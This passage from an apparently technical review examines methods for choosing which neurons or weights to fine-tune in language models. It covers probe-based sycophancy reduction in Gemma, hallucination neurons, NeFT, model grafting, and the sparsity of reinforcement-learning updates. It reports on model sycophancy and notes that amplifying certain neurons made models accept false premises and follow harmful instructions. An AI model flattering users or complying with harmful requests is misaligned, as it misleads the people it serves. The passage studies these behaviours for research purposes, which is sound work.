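The adversarial examples also changed which neurons scored highly. In RoBERTa, the rankings on ordinary and adversarial versions of a task were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.07), and suppressing the skill neurons from one version hurt performance on the other no more than suppressing random neurons did. In T5, the correlations were 0.57–0.84, and the same neurons mattered on both versions. So in some models, prompts that look similar to a person can lead to quite different selections of neurons.

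### Sparse autoencoders and the sycophancy experiment

Unlike Wang and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues trained the neurons they found. To reduce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or defer to their mistaken beliefs, they used a probe to choose which weights to train. The probe takes the features of a sparse autoencoder as input instead of raw activations.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list of features f, most of them zero. In its simplest form it computes

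f = ReLU(E x + b) and x ≈ D f + c

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the encoder E, the decoder D and the two lists of constants so that a few active features are enough to reconstruct x. Many neurons are polysemantic, and researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept instead. Each feature has its own column in D, which lists how much it adds to every entry of x.

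O'Brien and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google for which trained autoencoders already exist. They took factual questions and made a second version of each by inserting a false belief written by a language model. They then had another model, Gemini, answer both versions, producing an honest and a sycophantic answer. They encoded these texts with the autoencoders of nine layers in the smaller model and eleven in the larger one, kept each feature's maximum and mean activation over the text, and trained a linear probe to detect the sycophantic answers.

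To get from features back to the model, they multiplied each layer's probe weights v by the decoder. This gives every entry i of x the score

sᵢ = Dᵢ₁v₁ + Dᵢ₂v₂ + …

They pooled the scores from all the chosen layers, sorted them by absolute size, and took the largest until they made up 20% of the total absolute score. These were 3.2% of the entries in the 2B model and 2.8% in the 9B model. If the scores had followed a bell curve, reaching 20% would have taken the largest 7%, so the scores are more concentrated than a bell curve, but not extremely so. The entries that the mask leaves frozen hold the other 80% of the total.

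The selected entries are coordinates of the residual stream, not hidden units, although O'Brien and colleagues call them MLP neurons. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 of these coordinates and 9,216 hidden units per layer. If the 3.2% is a share of the coordinates in the nine chosen layers, it amounts to about 660 coordinates and about 18 million trainable weights. Decoding the autoencoder's features into coordinates also loses some of the interpretability that motivated using it, because one feature usually spreads over many coordinates and one coordinate contributes to many features.

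It is also unclear how much the autoencoder helped detect sycophancy. O'Brien and colleagues report in one place that a probe on raw activations reached 100% accuracy and the autoencoder probe 93–100%, but elsewhere they give about 60% for the raw probe and 80% for the autoencoder probe. When they trained the probe on one layer together with different sets of other layers, the decoded scores for that layer were nearly identical. This is a form of selection stability, but the comparison didn't use new data.

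They then trained the selected weights on honest answers to leading prompts. To the usual loss, they added a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs and a term based on the entropy of its predictions. The table shows how often each model chose the sycophantic option in three sets of two-option questions, before and after training. It includes a version in which they used the probe on raw activations to select the weights.

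| Model | Questions about language technology | Philosophy | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 91.3% | 90.4% | 50.2% |
| Trained, autoencoder probe | 50.0% | 50.2% | 79.6% |
| Trained, raw-activation probe | 50.3% | 54.0% | 86.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 98.6% | 98.7% | 74.2% |
| Trained, autoencoder probe | 83.4% | 60.8% | 86.1% |
| Trained, raw-activation probe | 79.9% | 69.6% | 92.2% |

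In both models, sycophancy fell on two of the question sets and rose on the third, though O'Brien and colleagues count the political questions among their successes. The scores of about 50% are also ambiguous, because a model could get them by ignoring the user's opinion, by starting to guess, or by always picking the same letter. On a broader sycophancy benchmark, both trained models copied the user's position less but accepted delusional statements slightly more often.

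The two probes picked very different coordinates, yet the training results were similar, so many other choices might have worked about as well. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test this directly by training a random set of coordinates, nor did they compare with full fine-tuning on the same data. Their comparisons with earlier methods for reducing sycophancy don't isolate the effect of which weights were trained, because those methods also used different training data.

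They also didn't measure general abilities such as knowledge or reasoning, although they warn that it is easy to train a few neurons too much or too little, which can cause catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier abilities. Without those measurements, readers can't tell whether the models became more independent of the user or just worse at answering.

More generally, the features a probe relies on most may not control the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the features a probe relied on into those the model also used and those only the probe used. Removing the shared features changed the model's answers substantially more often than removing the same number of random features. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's readings but not the model's behaviour. A developer who selects weights using only a probe may therefore train weights that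 detect sycophancy but don't produce it.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

Researchers often support claims that neurons are task-specific by comparing the neurons selected for different tasks. The overlap means little without knowing how much to expect by chance, which depends on how many neurons each selection contains and how the researchers count overlap.

Suppose two selections each contain a random 40% of the neurons. A neuron has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance of being in both, so the shared neurons make up 16/40 = 40% of each selection. Together the two selections cover 40 + 40 − 16 = 64% of the neurons. The shared neurons make up 16/64 = 25% of this union, a measure called intersection over union, or Jaccard similarity. For two random selections of a fraction p of the neurons, the shared fraction of each selection is p and the Jaccard similarity is p / (2 − p).

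| Fraction selected each time | Chance overlap, as a share of one selection | Chance overlap, as intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

*SelectInfer* is designed to run models on small devices by loading only the most useful neurons. It scores each neuron by summing its absolute activations over all tokens. The top 40% of neurons for different tasks overlap by 24–26%, and the paper concludes from this that each task activates its own set of neurons.

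The paper never defines its overlap measure. If the figure is a share of one selection, it is far below the 40% expected by chance, which would mean that selecting a neuron for one task makes it less likely to be selected for another. Intersection over union, with its chance level of 25%, is more plausible, but then the selections for two tasks overlap no more than random ones would. This would be surprising for a model in which many neurons are active on almost any text.

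The near-chance overlap also conflicts with another measurement in the same paper, where the top 40% for question answering, summarisation and translation overlapped by 68–72%. A difference in measures can't explain the gap, because selections that share 68–72% of their members have an intersection over union of 52–56%. The near-chance figure could come from an error, such as comparing neurons by position in two lists that were ordered differently, but the published description isn't enough to confirm this.

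The 24–26% figure is therefore not good evidence for task-specific neurons. If the higher figure is right, the neurons picked for different tasks overlap about as much as those picked from different batches of prompts for the same task, which overlapped by 58.6–69.5%. Most of the agreement within a task could then come from neurons that are active regardless of the task. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the batches within a task had only ten prompts each, while the comparison between tasks used a hundred, and smaller samples give noisier rankings. A fair test would use the same number of prompts for both.

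*SelectInfer* includes a useful random control. With 70% of its hidden units loaded, Llama-3.2-3B answered 11.6% of one set of reading questions exactly right when the units were chosen by score, and 0.3% when they were chosen at random. The difference was much smaller in Qwen2.5-3B, at 35.7% against 29.7%. The scores clearly identify neurons that the model needs. But the loaded set combined neurons for the task with generally active ones, and a random choice will drop some of the keystone neurons, so the control supports the claim that highly active neurons are important but not that they are specific to the task.

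When selections are very small, almost any overlap exceeds chance. Two random sets of ten neurons out of 350,000 would almost never share even one. Yet a method may favour the same neurons for every task only because they are more active than others. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest this is one reason T5's neuron rankings for unrelated tasks were positively correlated, since neurons that are almost never active always rank at the bottom. A fairer comparison would use random neurons whose activity is similar to that of the selected ones.

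### Are hallucination neurons specific and causal?

The most thorough tests of probe-selected neurons concern hallucination, in which a model confidently gives a false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked models trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each hidden unit, they measured the size of its output relative to the output of the whole MLP:

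contribution = |a| × ‖d‖ / ‖h‖

Here a is the unit's activation, d is its output vector, h is the MLP's full output, and the double bars denote a vector's length. The researchers averaged this quantity over the tokens that stated the answer and trained a probe to recognise the false answers. An L1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of all the weights to the probe's loss, made most of the weights exactly zero. The units with positive weights, fewer than 0.1% of the total, became the "H-neurons".

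In Mistral-7B, a probe on these neurons identified false answers to trivia questions with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for the same number of random neurons. It also worked on biomedical questions. When Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's objections and follow harmful instructions. They concluded that the neurons promote excessive compliance, and that hallucination is one result. The probes also worked on the base models, before instruction tuning. In most of the models, instruction tuning had changed these neurons less than average.

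*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hallucination really happens in such neurons. The study used three sets of questions and two models with 348,160 hidden units each, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. The L1 probe selected only two to nine neurons each time. It still detected false answers to biomedical questions well, with an AUROC of 0.974 in Gemma. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random false answer higher than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance. On questions that people had typed into a search engine, the AUROC was only 0.628.

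The L1 penalty makes the choice of neurons partly arbitrary. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is 1 whether the weights are 1 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.5. If one neuron's activation is slightly larger, the solution with the smallest penalty puts all the weight on that neuron and drops the other, although both carry the same information. An L2 penalty adds up squared weights instead, so it is 1 for the first pair of weights and 0.5 for the second, and the probe shares the weight between the neurons.

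Cavus and colleagues found several signs of this problem in Gemma. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When they resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the average intersection over union was 0.45–0.69. When they replaced the L1 penalty with L2, at most a quarter of the selected neurons were still among the top-ranked ones.

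They also compared the selections across datasets. In Gemma, the ten neurons selected for trivia and the eight selected for biomedical questions had four in common, far more than expected by chance. The biomedical and search-engine selections shared none, yet a probe trained on the search-engine questions still detected false biomedical answers with an AUROC of 0.809. Different neurons can therefore carry much the same signal, so a lack of overlap doesn't prove that two datasets involve different mechanisms.

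Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much less transfer between more varied tasks. They trained probes in five models on six domains, including law, finance, moral judgement and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain but 0.563 across domains. In one model, a probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so the activity that accompanied wrong answers about code tended to accompany right answers about morality. But they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, even when the task was to classify the sentiment of financial news or spot a vulnerability in code, so the poor transfer may partly reflect different kinds of error rather than different neurons for inventing facts.

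The causal evidence is weak in both follow-up studies. When Vaddi and Vaddi silenced the selected neurons in three models, the rate of wrong answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling the neurons' activations had no significant effect either. They conclude that the neurons mark hallucination but can't be used to control it, though they note that Gao and colleagues had measured compliance instead of factual accuracy.

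Cavus and colleagues report that silencing nine neurons in Gemma caused a statistically significant drop in trivia accuracy, from 49.6% to 47.2%. But silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop can't be attributed to which neurons were selected. They tested significance by comparing the silenced model with the untouched one, not with the random control. In MedGemma, silencing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while silencing random ones raised it by 1.8 points, which suggests that noise could account for effects of this size.

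The direction of the effect is also odd. If the neurons caused hallucinations, silencing them should make the answers more accurate, but it lowered accuracy, as did doubling their activations. One possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, including any whose activity was associated with correct answers, whereas Gao and colleagues kept only those with positive weights. Silencing the neurons may also have damaged the model in general, which Cavus and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test.

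Cavus and colleagues propose a stricter control that they have not yet run. It would silence neurons that the probe left out but that are highly correlated with the selected ones. If this had the same effect as silencing the selected neurons, a developer could build many different masks that work equally well, and an unstable selection would not necessarily make training results unstable.

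## How are neurons found by comparing a model before and after training?

Methods that use gradients, probes or activation patterns score neurons in the model's current state, so they may miss weights that a new skill will need. To avoid this, a developer can first train all the weights and see which ones change. The developer then resets the weights and trains the model again, updating only those that changed most or that account for most of the improvement. The same comparison works on a finished reinforcement-learning run, where a mask can mark every weight that changed at all.

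### Training twice

The method comes from research on pruning, which makes networks smaller by removing weights. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) trained small networks on images of handwritten digits, removed many of the weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained the networks again. The pruned networks learned the task well, but did much worse when their remaining weights started from new random values.

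Ansell, Ponti and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to fine-tuning in *Composable Sparse Fine-Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They first train all the weights, then rank individual weights by how far each has moved, |new − old|, and retrain only the top ones. The other weights stay at their pre-trained values instead of being removed. They tested this by training models on a task in English and measuring performance in languages with little or no training data.

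Selecting the weights that moved most gave 71.1% accuracy at labelling parts of speech, compared with 69.2% for the same number of random weights. On the harder task of working out the grammatical structure of sentences, the scores were 37.8% and 33.9%. The leading alternative at the time, which adds small trainable layers to a frozen model, scored 68.6% and 34.1% on the two tasks. Selecting weights by movement therefore helped, but random weights did about as well as the added layers.

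How far a weight moves can also depend on its position in the network. In early trials by Ansell and colleagues, most of the selected weights were in the embedding matrix, which converts between tokens and lists of numbers, and performance suffered. They suspected that these weights moved so much because they are close to the model's output, and fixed the problem by freezing the output copy of the matrix.

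### How NeFT chooses its rows

Xu and colleagues brought the recipe to large language models and whole rows of weights. Their method, NeFT, has four steps:

1. Train every weight of the original model on the task for a limited number of steps.
2. Compare each row of weights with the same row in the original model, using cosine similarity.
3. Select the rows with the lowest similarity.
4. Go back to the original model and train it on the task with a mask that selects only these rows.

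Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For a row w that has become w′, it is

similarity = (w · w′) / (‖w‖ × ‖w′‖)

Suppose two rows start out identical and training changes them by almost the same amount:

| | Row A | Row B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50, −0.20, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.50, −0.20, 0.80, 0.10 |
| After training | 0.55, −0.22, 0.88, 0.11 | 0.50, −0.20, 0.80, 0.20 |
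| Length of the change | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.000 | 0.995 |

For row B, the dot product is 0.95 and the two lengths are 0.9695 and 0.9849, so the similarity is 0.95 / (0.9695 × 0.9849) = 0.995. Every weight in row A has grown by 10%, which leaves the row's direction unchanged. NeFT would therefore select row B and freeze row A. Ansell and colleagues' rule would first pick the last weight of row B, which moved by 0.10, and then the third weight of row A, which moved by 0.08.

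In real models, the similarities are usually closer still to 1. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found similarities above 0.99 for whole transformer blocks in all eight comparisons. Within one block of Qwen2.5-7B, they ranged from 0.9997 to 1.0000. A similarity of 0.9997 corresponds to a turn of 1.4 degrees. Single rows may vary more than this, but NeFT still has to rank them by small differences. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, has no value between 0.9961 and 1, so computing the similarities in that format would leave most rows tied.

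The ranking may also favour rows that start with small weights, because the same amount of change alters their direction more than that of rows with larger weights. Optimisers such as AdamW make this more likely, because they scale updates so that weights with small and large gradients move by similar amounts. Some rows could then rank highly whatever the task.

### The earlier experiment with a probe

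Before developing this method, Xu and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment that chose neurons with linear probes. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained a probe on each layer's hidden states, averaged over the tokens of an example. They then used cosine similarity to select the 100,000 neurons whose weights best matched the probes' directions. These neurons contained about 6% of the model's weights. The later method instead uses cosine similarity to compare a neuron's weights before and after training.

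Training only these neurons gave 80.2% accuracy in German, compared with 67.0% for full fine-tuning. The gains were smaller in French (76.9% against 70.7%) and English (84.9% against 82.8%). Xu and colleagues switched to comparing weights because they considered probes inadequate for complex tasks such as translation, which have no small set of labels to predict. The name NeFT can refer to either approach. O'Brien and colleagues use it for the masked training of sycophancy neurons they selected with probes.

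### Results on translation

The main experiments used the chat version of Llama-2-7B and selected rows only from the up and down projections, because the training software made the other matrices difficult to mask. The standard setting trained 9% of the model's weights, or about 21% of the weights in those projections. The table gives BLEU scores, which range from 0 to 100 and measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The LoRA version has about as many trainable weights as NeFT.

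| Language pair (training examples) | Original model | Full fine-tuning | All up and down projections | LoRA | NeFT, 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese (20,000) | 3.2 | 22.2 | 24.3 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| English to French (20,000) | 7.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 | 32.3 | 34.1 |
| French to Chinese (20,000) | 1.9 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 22.8 | 24.1 |
| Hindi to Chinese (4,500) | 0.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 10.7 |
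| English to Bosnian (10,000) | 0.4 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| English to Maori (10,000) | 0.3 | 13.6 | 14.4 | 4.3 | 13.1 |

NeFT had the highest score on every pair except English to Maori, where full fine-tuning and training all the up and down projections did better. The original model could barely translate into Maori, so training may have needed to change more weights, although the original model was also poor at Bosnian and NeFT still scored highest there. NeFT's lead over LoRA depends on the size of the mask. When NeFT trained 0.4% of the weights, it scored 27.2 on English to Chinese, the same as LoRA with a similar number of trainable weights.

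The comparison with full fine-tuning is less convincing, because full fine-tuning did surprisingly badly. On English-to-Chinese translation, it scored lower than training only the embeddings, which are 2% of the weights. When Xu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on general instructions, the model scored 24.7% on MMLU after full fine-tuning and 46.6% after NeFT. MMLU is a general-knowledge test with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. A learning rate too high for full fine-tuning could explain the low MMLU score, and would make any method that changes fewer weights look better.

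A later comparison by some of the same researchers supports this suspicion. In *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning*, full fine-tuning worked properly and scored higher than NeFT on school mathematics problems in all three models: 84.9% against 83.6% in Qwen2.5-7B, 77.7% against 74.4% in Llama-3.1-8B, and 57.2% against 56.7% in Mistral-7B. On summaries of conversations and biomedical questions, the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other. NeFT did preserve more of Qwen's general abilities after the mathematics training, averaging 65.1 on three benchmarks compared with 58.1 for full fine-tuning. The large gains in translation quality may therefore be due more to the original baseline's poor performance than to the choice of neurons.

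### Language pairs outside the training data

Xu and colleagues also tested each model on language pairs it hadn't been trained on. Their appendix compares NeFT with LoRA, again at about 9% of the weights, but doesn't include full fine-tuning:

| Trained on | Tested on | Original model | LoRA | NeFT, 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | French to Chinese | 1.9 | 22.6 | 24.0 |
| English to Chinese | Hindi to Chinese | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
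| French to Chinese | English to Chinese | 3.2 | 24.5 | 24.7 |
| French to Chinese | Hindi to Chinese | 0.4 | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| Hindi to Chinese | English to Chinese | 3.2 | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| Hindi to Chinese | French to Chinese | 1.9 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| English to French | Hindi to French | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Hindi to French | English to French | 7.0 | 16.5 | 8.8 |

Training on English to Chinese improved French to Chinese translation almost as much as training on French to Chinese directly, which gave a score of 24.1. Much of what the model learned was therefore probably how to translate into Chinese in general, rather than how to handle one source language. The neurons NeFT selects for a language pair are not specific to that pair.

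After training on Hindi, however, NeFT transferred much worse than LoRA, and its translations from English and French into Chinese were worse than the original model's. In this case, larger masks did more damage. With 12% of the weights trained on Hindi to Chinese, the English to Chinese score fell to 0.04, although the Hindi to Chinese score rose to 11.2. The Hindi dataset was also the smallest, so the source language may not be the only reason for the poor transfer.

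### How exact does the selection have to be?

To measure how stable the selection is, Xu and colleagues repeated it for English to Chinese with a different sample of 20,000 examples, with 100,000 examples, and with a model that had trained for only 800 steps. The table adds the overlap expected between two random selections from the up and down projections. This figure assumes that the reported overlap is a share of one selection.

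| Share of the model selected | Different sample | 20,000 or 100,000 examples | Early or converged model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 63% | 61% | 63% | 7% |
| 6% | 68% | 65% | 68% | 14% |
| 9% | 72% | 68% | 72% | 21% |
| 12% | 76% | 71% | 75% | 28% |

All of these overlaps are far above chance. They rise with the size of the selection, but larger selections also overlap more by chance, which accounts for much of the increase. For different samples, the overlap is 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement at the smallest size and 66% at the largest.

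The remaining differences hardly affected the results. More than a quarter of the rows differed between the masks from the 800-step model and the converged model, but the masks led to similar BLEU scores of 28.5 and 28.7, respectively. With six examples per step, 800 steps cover 4,800 examples, about a quarter of the dataset. Stopping there makes the first run much shorter, but the run still updates every weight and so needs as much memory as full fine-tuning. Predicting the mask from a tiny trial run would take even less computation. Rows chosen on one sample also worked on another, where they scored 28.6, compared with 28.5 for rows chosen on that second sample.

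Xu and colleagues conclude that "approximate selections are found to be adequate". They also tested whether the ranking matters. Starting from the 3% of weights in the least similar rows, they added either the next rows in the ranking or rows from the opposite end, which had barely changed direction. They measured translation quality with COMET, a neural network that scores translations.

| Weights added to the first 3% | Next in the ranking | From the opposite end |
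|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| 3% | 81.9 | 81.5 |
| 6% | 82.3 | 81.2 |
| 9% | 82.1 | 80.8 |

Adding rows from the opposite end made the model slightly worse, so the ranking contains useful information. But even when these rows made up three-quarters of the mask, the model scored 80.8, compared with 74.5 for full fine-tuning. Most of the gain over full fine-tuning therefore didn't depend on using only the least similar rows. Every version included the same first 3%, so we can't tell from this experiment how well the opposite end would do alone. The original study had no random control, but *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning* later added one. On the mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B, training random neurons gave a score of 62.2%, compared with 83.6% for NeFT.

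The overlap table compares only English-to-Chinese runs, so the high overlap doesn't show that the selected rows are specific to translation. Xu and colleagues also combined rows chosen for translation with rows chosen for summarisation. They give the size of each selection as 9% of the model in one place and 6% in another, and the combined set as 12%. Two selections of 6% would add up to 12% only if they shared no rows, but even random selections would share some. If each was 9%, they shared two-thirds of their weights, nearly as much as two selections for the same task. The published description doesn't settle which figure is right, but 9% would fit with some rows changing a lot in almost any training run.

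### Effects on neurons that never changed

Training some rows also changes the inputs that other rows receive. To look for these effects, Xu and colleagues measured the correlation between each neuron's weights and the hidden states of earlier layers, then ranked the neurons by their highest correlation. They called a neuron strongly affected if its rank differed by more than 100,000 places between two trained models. Many of these neurons had been frozen throughout training.

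A frozen neuron can change rank because its inputs have changed or because other neurons have moved above it. The correlation also does not test causation. Still, the result weakens the claim that a mask makes fine-tuning easy to inspect, because neurons outside the mask may also behave differently after training.

### Transplanting weights instead of retraining them

A weight can move a long way without contributing much to the new skill. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, therefore looked for the weights that carry the improvement. Their method, model grafting, copies a few weights from a fine-tuned model into the original one:

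grafted weights = mask × fine-tuned weights + (1 − mask) × original weights

The grafted model uses the fine-tuned value of each weight where the mask is 1 and the original value where it is 0. The goal is to find the mask with at most s ones that gives the lowest task loss. The weights are not trained further, so if the grafted model performs well, the copied changes are enough for the task on their own.

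There are far too many possible masks to test them all, so Panigrahi and colleagues learned one by gradient descent. They started with a base mask of the weights that had moved most and gave each weight an adjustable number S:

mask = base × (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − base) × σ(S)

The sigmoid σ(S) is how far the optimisation reverses the base mask's choice for that weight. It starts near zero, so the first mask is almost identical to the base mask. The researchers then adjusted S for 100 steps to reduce the task loss, keeping both sets of model weights fixed.

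They applied this to RoBERTa-base, which they had fine-tuned on 13 classification tasks. With up to 4,096 training examples per class, fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of those eligible, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. GPT-2 small needed 0.05%. The table shows four of the RoBERTa tasks. The scores are accuracy for the first three and F1, which combines precision and recall, for the last. "Retrained" means the researchers trained the original model again using the learned mask.

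| Task | Full fine-tuning | Grafted, 0.01% | Random graft, 0.01% | Retrained, 0.01% | Training only biases, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 92.3 | 92.4 | 77.8 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| Topic of news stories | 92.7 | 91.1 | 65.8 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| Whether a text answers a question | 88.0 | 84.7 | 50.7 | 87.4 | 87.8 |
| Whether two questions are duplicates | 79.6 | 76.3 | 51.6 | 78.1 | 79.4 |

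The random graft shows that the choice of weights matters when a developer only copies them. It is a weaker control than training random weights, because transplanting a random 0.01% of a model leaves it almost unchanged, whereas trained weights can adapt. Panigrahi and colleagues also made masks based on Fisher information, computed from the model before fine-tuning, and these made poor grafts at this size too. One such graft scored 65.1% at judging whether a text answers a question. Of the weights selected by either the Fisher masks or the learned masks, only about 8% were selected by both.

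The last column distinguishes the weights that can learn a task from those that carry the skill after full fine-tuning. Training only the biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its output, worked about as well as full fine-tuning. But copying only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model gave poor results. Weights can therefore learn a task even if they don't carry the skill after full fine-tuning, so finding where full fine-tuning put a skill doesn't establish that a developer has to train those weights to produce it.

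Retraining can also lead to a different solution, even with the same mask. Panigrahi and colleagues took models that had learned to judge whether a text answers a question and tested them on judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The grafted model scored 80.1%, the retrained one 66.4% and the fully fine-tuned one 62.1%. The graft keeps only some of the changes from full fine-tuning, so it may leave out ones that suited the original dataset but didn't generalise.

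### Why movement failed for grafting but worked for NeFT

Panigrahi and colleagues found that grafting the weights that moved most worked much worse than grafting those selected by the learned mask, especially when the mask was very small. This may be partly because a change's effect on the loss depends on the gradient as well as the size of the change. If a weight moves by 0.10 where the loss has a slope of −0.1, the loss falls by about 0.01. If another weight moves by only 0.02 where the slope is −2, the loss falls by about 0.04. Ranking by movement puts the first weight higher, although the second lowers the loss four times as much. Changes may also work only in combination, so copying one without the others could achieve little.

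These results are compatible with NeFT. A graft has to work with every other weight at its original value, but NeFT retrains its selected rows, which can then compensate for changes the mask left out. NeFT's standard mask also contains 9% of the model, 900 times the proportion in the smallest grafts, so it can include many irrelevant rows and still have enough useful ones. Movement was a reasonable starting point for grafting too, since the learned masks kept many of the base mask's weights.

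Measuring how much neurons change during training would still be a poor way to find those that already perform their function beforehand. For instance, even if a developer wanted to alter the H-neurons of Gao and colleagues, NeFT would tend to rank them low, because instruction tuning changes them relatively little.

Grafting can work less well with some optimisers. The results above come from models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues used AdamW on a single task, they found a small mask that worked well only if they added an L1 penalty on how far the weights moved. AdamW may spread the improvement over many small changes, while the penalty encourages most weights to stay where they are. When the team used AdamW to train one model on eight tasks at once, small masks worked without the penalty. How concentrated a skill appears therefore depends partly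 on how the model was trained.

The starting mask also affects how separate different tasks look. In the eight-task model, masks that started empty overlapped little, and each mainly helped its own task and similar ones. The masks overlapped more when the researchers started them all from the same set of weights, the ones that moved most in training.

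## Does reinforcement learning change only a small sub-network?

Xu and colleagues and Panigrahi and colleagues decided in advance how many weights their masks would select. With reinforcement learning, a sub-network seems to appear without any mask. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only 5–30% of weights change, even when all of them are free to. However, the changed weights are scattered across almost every neuron, and so few change largely because weights are stored in 16 bits.

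### How many weights change

Mukherjee and colleagues compare a model before and after training and calculate its update sparsity:

update sparsity = 1 − (number of changed weights / number of weights)

A sparsity of 80% means 20% of the weights changed. Two values count as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001, which allows for limited numerical precision.

They applied this to ten released models trained with seven methods. Some of these methods, such as PPO and GRPO, are reinforcement learning in the usual sense. Others, such as DPO (direct preference optimisation), use a fixed set of better and worse answers. This training left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6–15% for SFT. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, kept 86.0% of its weights unchanged.

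These percentages depend heavily on the tolerance. An appendix repeats the count with smaller tolerances, down to 10⁻⁸:

| Model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
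| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |

For the KTO model, the share of changed weights rises from 4% to 28%. The appendix also lists a model outside the main ten, trained with a preference method called ORPO, in which only 53.2% of the weights were unchanged even at the looser tolerance.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, consider any fixed tolerance unreliable because, for example, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged. They instead count a weight as changed whenever its stored 16-bit value differs after training. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged in the models they examined, and SFT left 0.6–18.8% unchanged.

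*Sparsity Curse*, a study of model merging by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), uses the fixed tolerance on two of the models that Zhu and colleagues examined. It reports that 77.4% of the weights in DeepScaleR and 70.3% in DeepCoder were unchanged. Zhu and colleagues report 53.8% and 45.5%, so the fixed tolerance misses about half of the changes.

On average, reinforcement learning still leaves far more weights unchanged than SFT does, but Wu and colleagues found exceptions. SFT on mathematics left 60.4% of one model's weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left only 46.5% of another model's weights unchanged.

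The size of the sub-network that reinforcement learning changes also depends on how long training lasts. Wu and colleagues followed two models, with 1 billion and 4 billion weights, through training with PPO and found that sparsity declined as training continued. The two lowest figures for reinforcement learning in Zhu and colleagues' list, 36% and 38%, come from training a small model for more than 3,000 steps, which is unusually long. Mukherjee and colleagues analysed a run with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that rewards intermediate steps as well as final answers, and found that sparsity fell and then levelled off near 80%.

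### Where the changes are

Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in nearly every layer and weight matrix. The exceptions were the layer normalisation weights, a small group that rescales the residual stream, which hardly changed. If 20% of a model's weights change and the changes are spread evenly, about 819 of the 4,096 weights in a row change, so almost every neuron is slightly different after training. This sub-network is therefore very different from the lists of a few hundred or a few thousand neurons that other methods produce.

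The changed weights are not spread perfectly evenly. Zhu and colleagues saw bands of frequently changed weights along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and the columns of the output matrix, so some units in the attention heads change more than others. A developer could try to train only those units, but that would freeze many other weights that normally change.

The changes also have nearly full rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it contains, and LoRA keeps the rank of its changes low by design. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the average rank of the changes in four models was 99.2–99.8% of the maximum, so a LoRA of rank 8 could not reproduce them exactly. Sparsity and low rank are different restrictions. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose only non-zero entries fill its diagonal has full rank, although 99.98% of its entries are zero.

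### How rounding hides small updates

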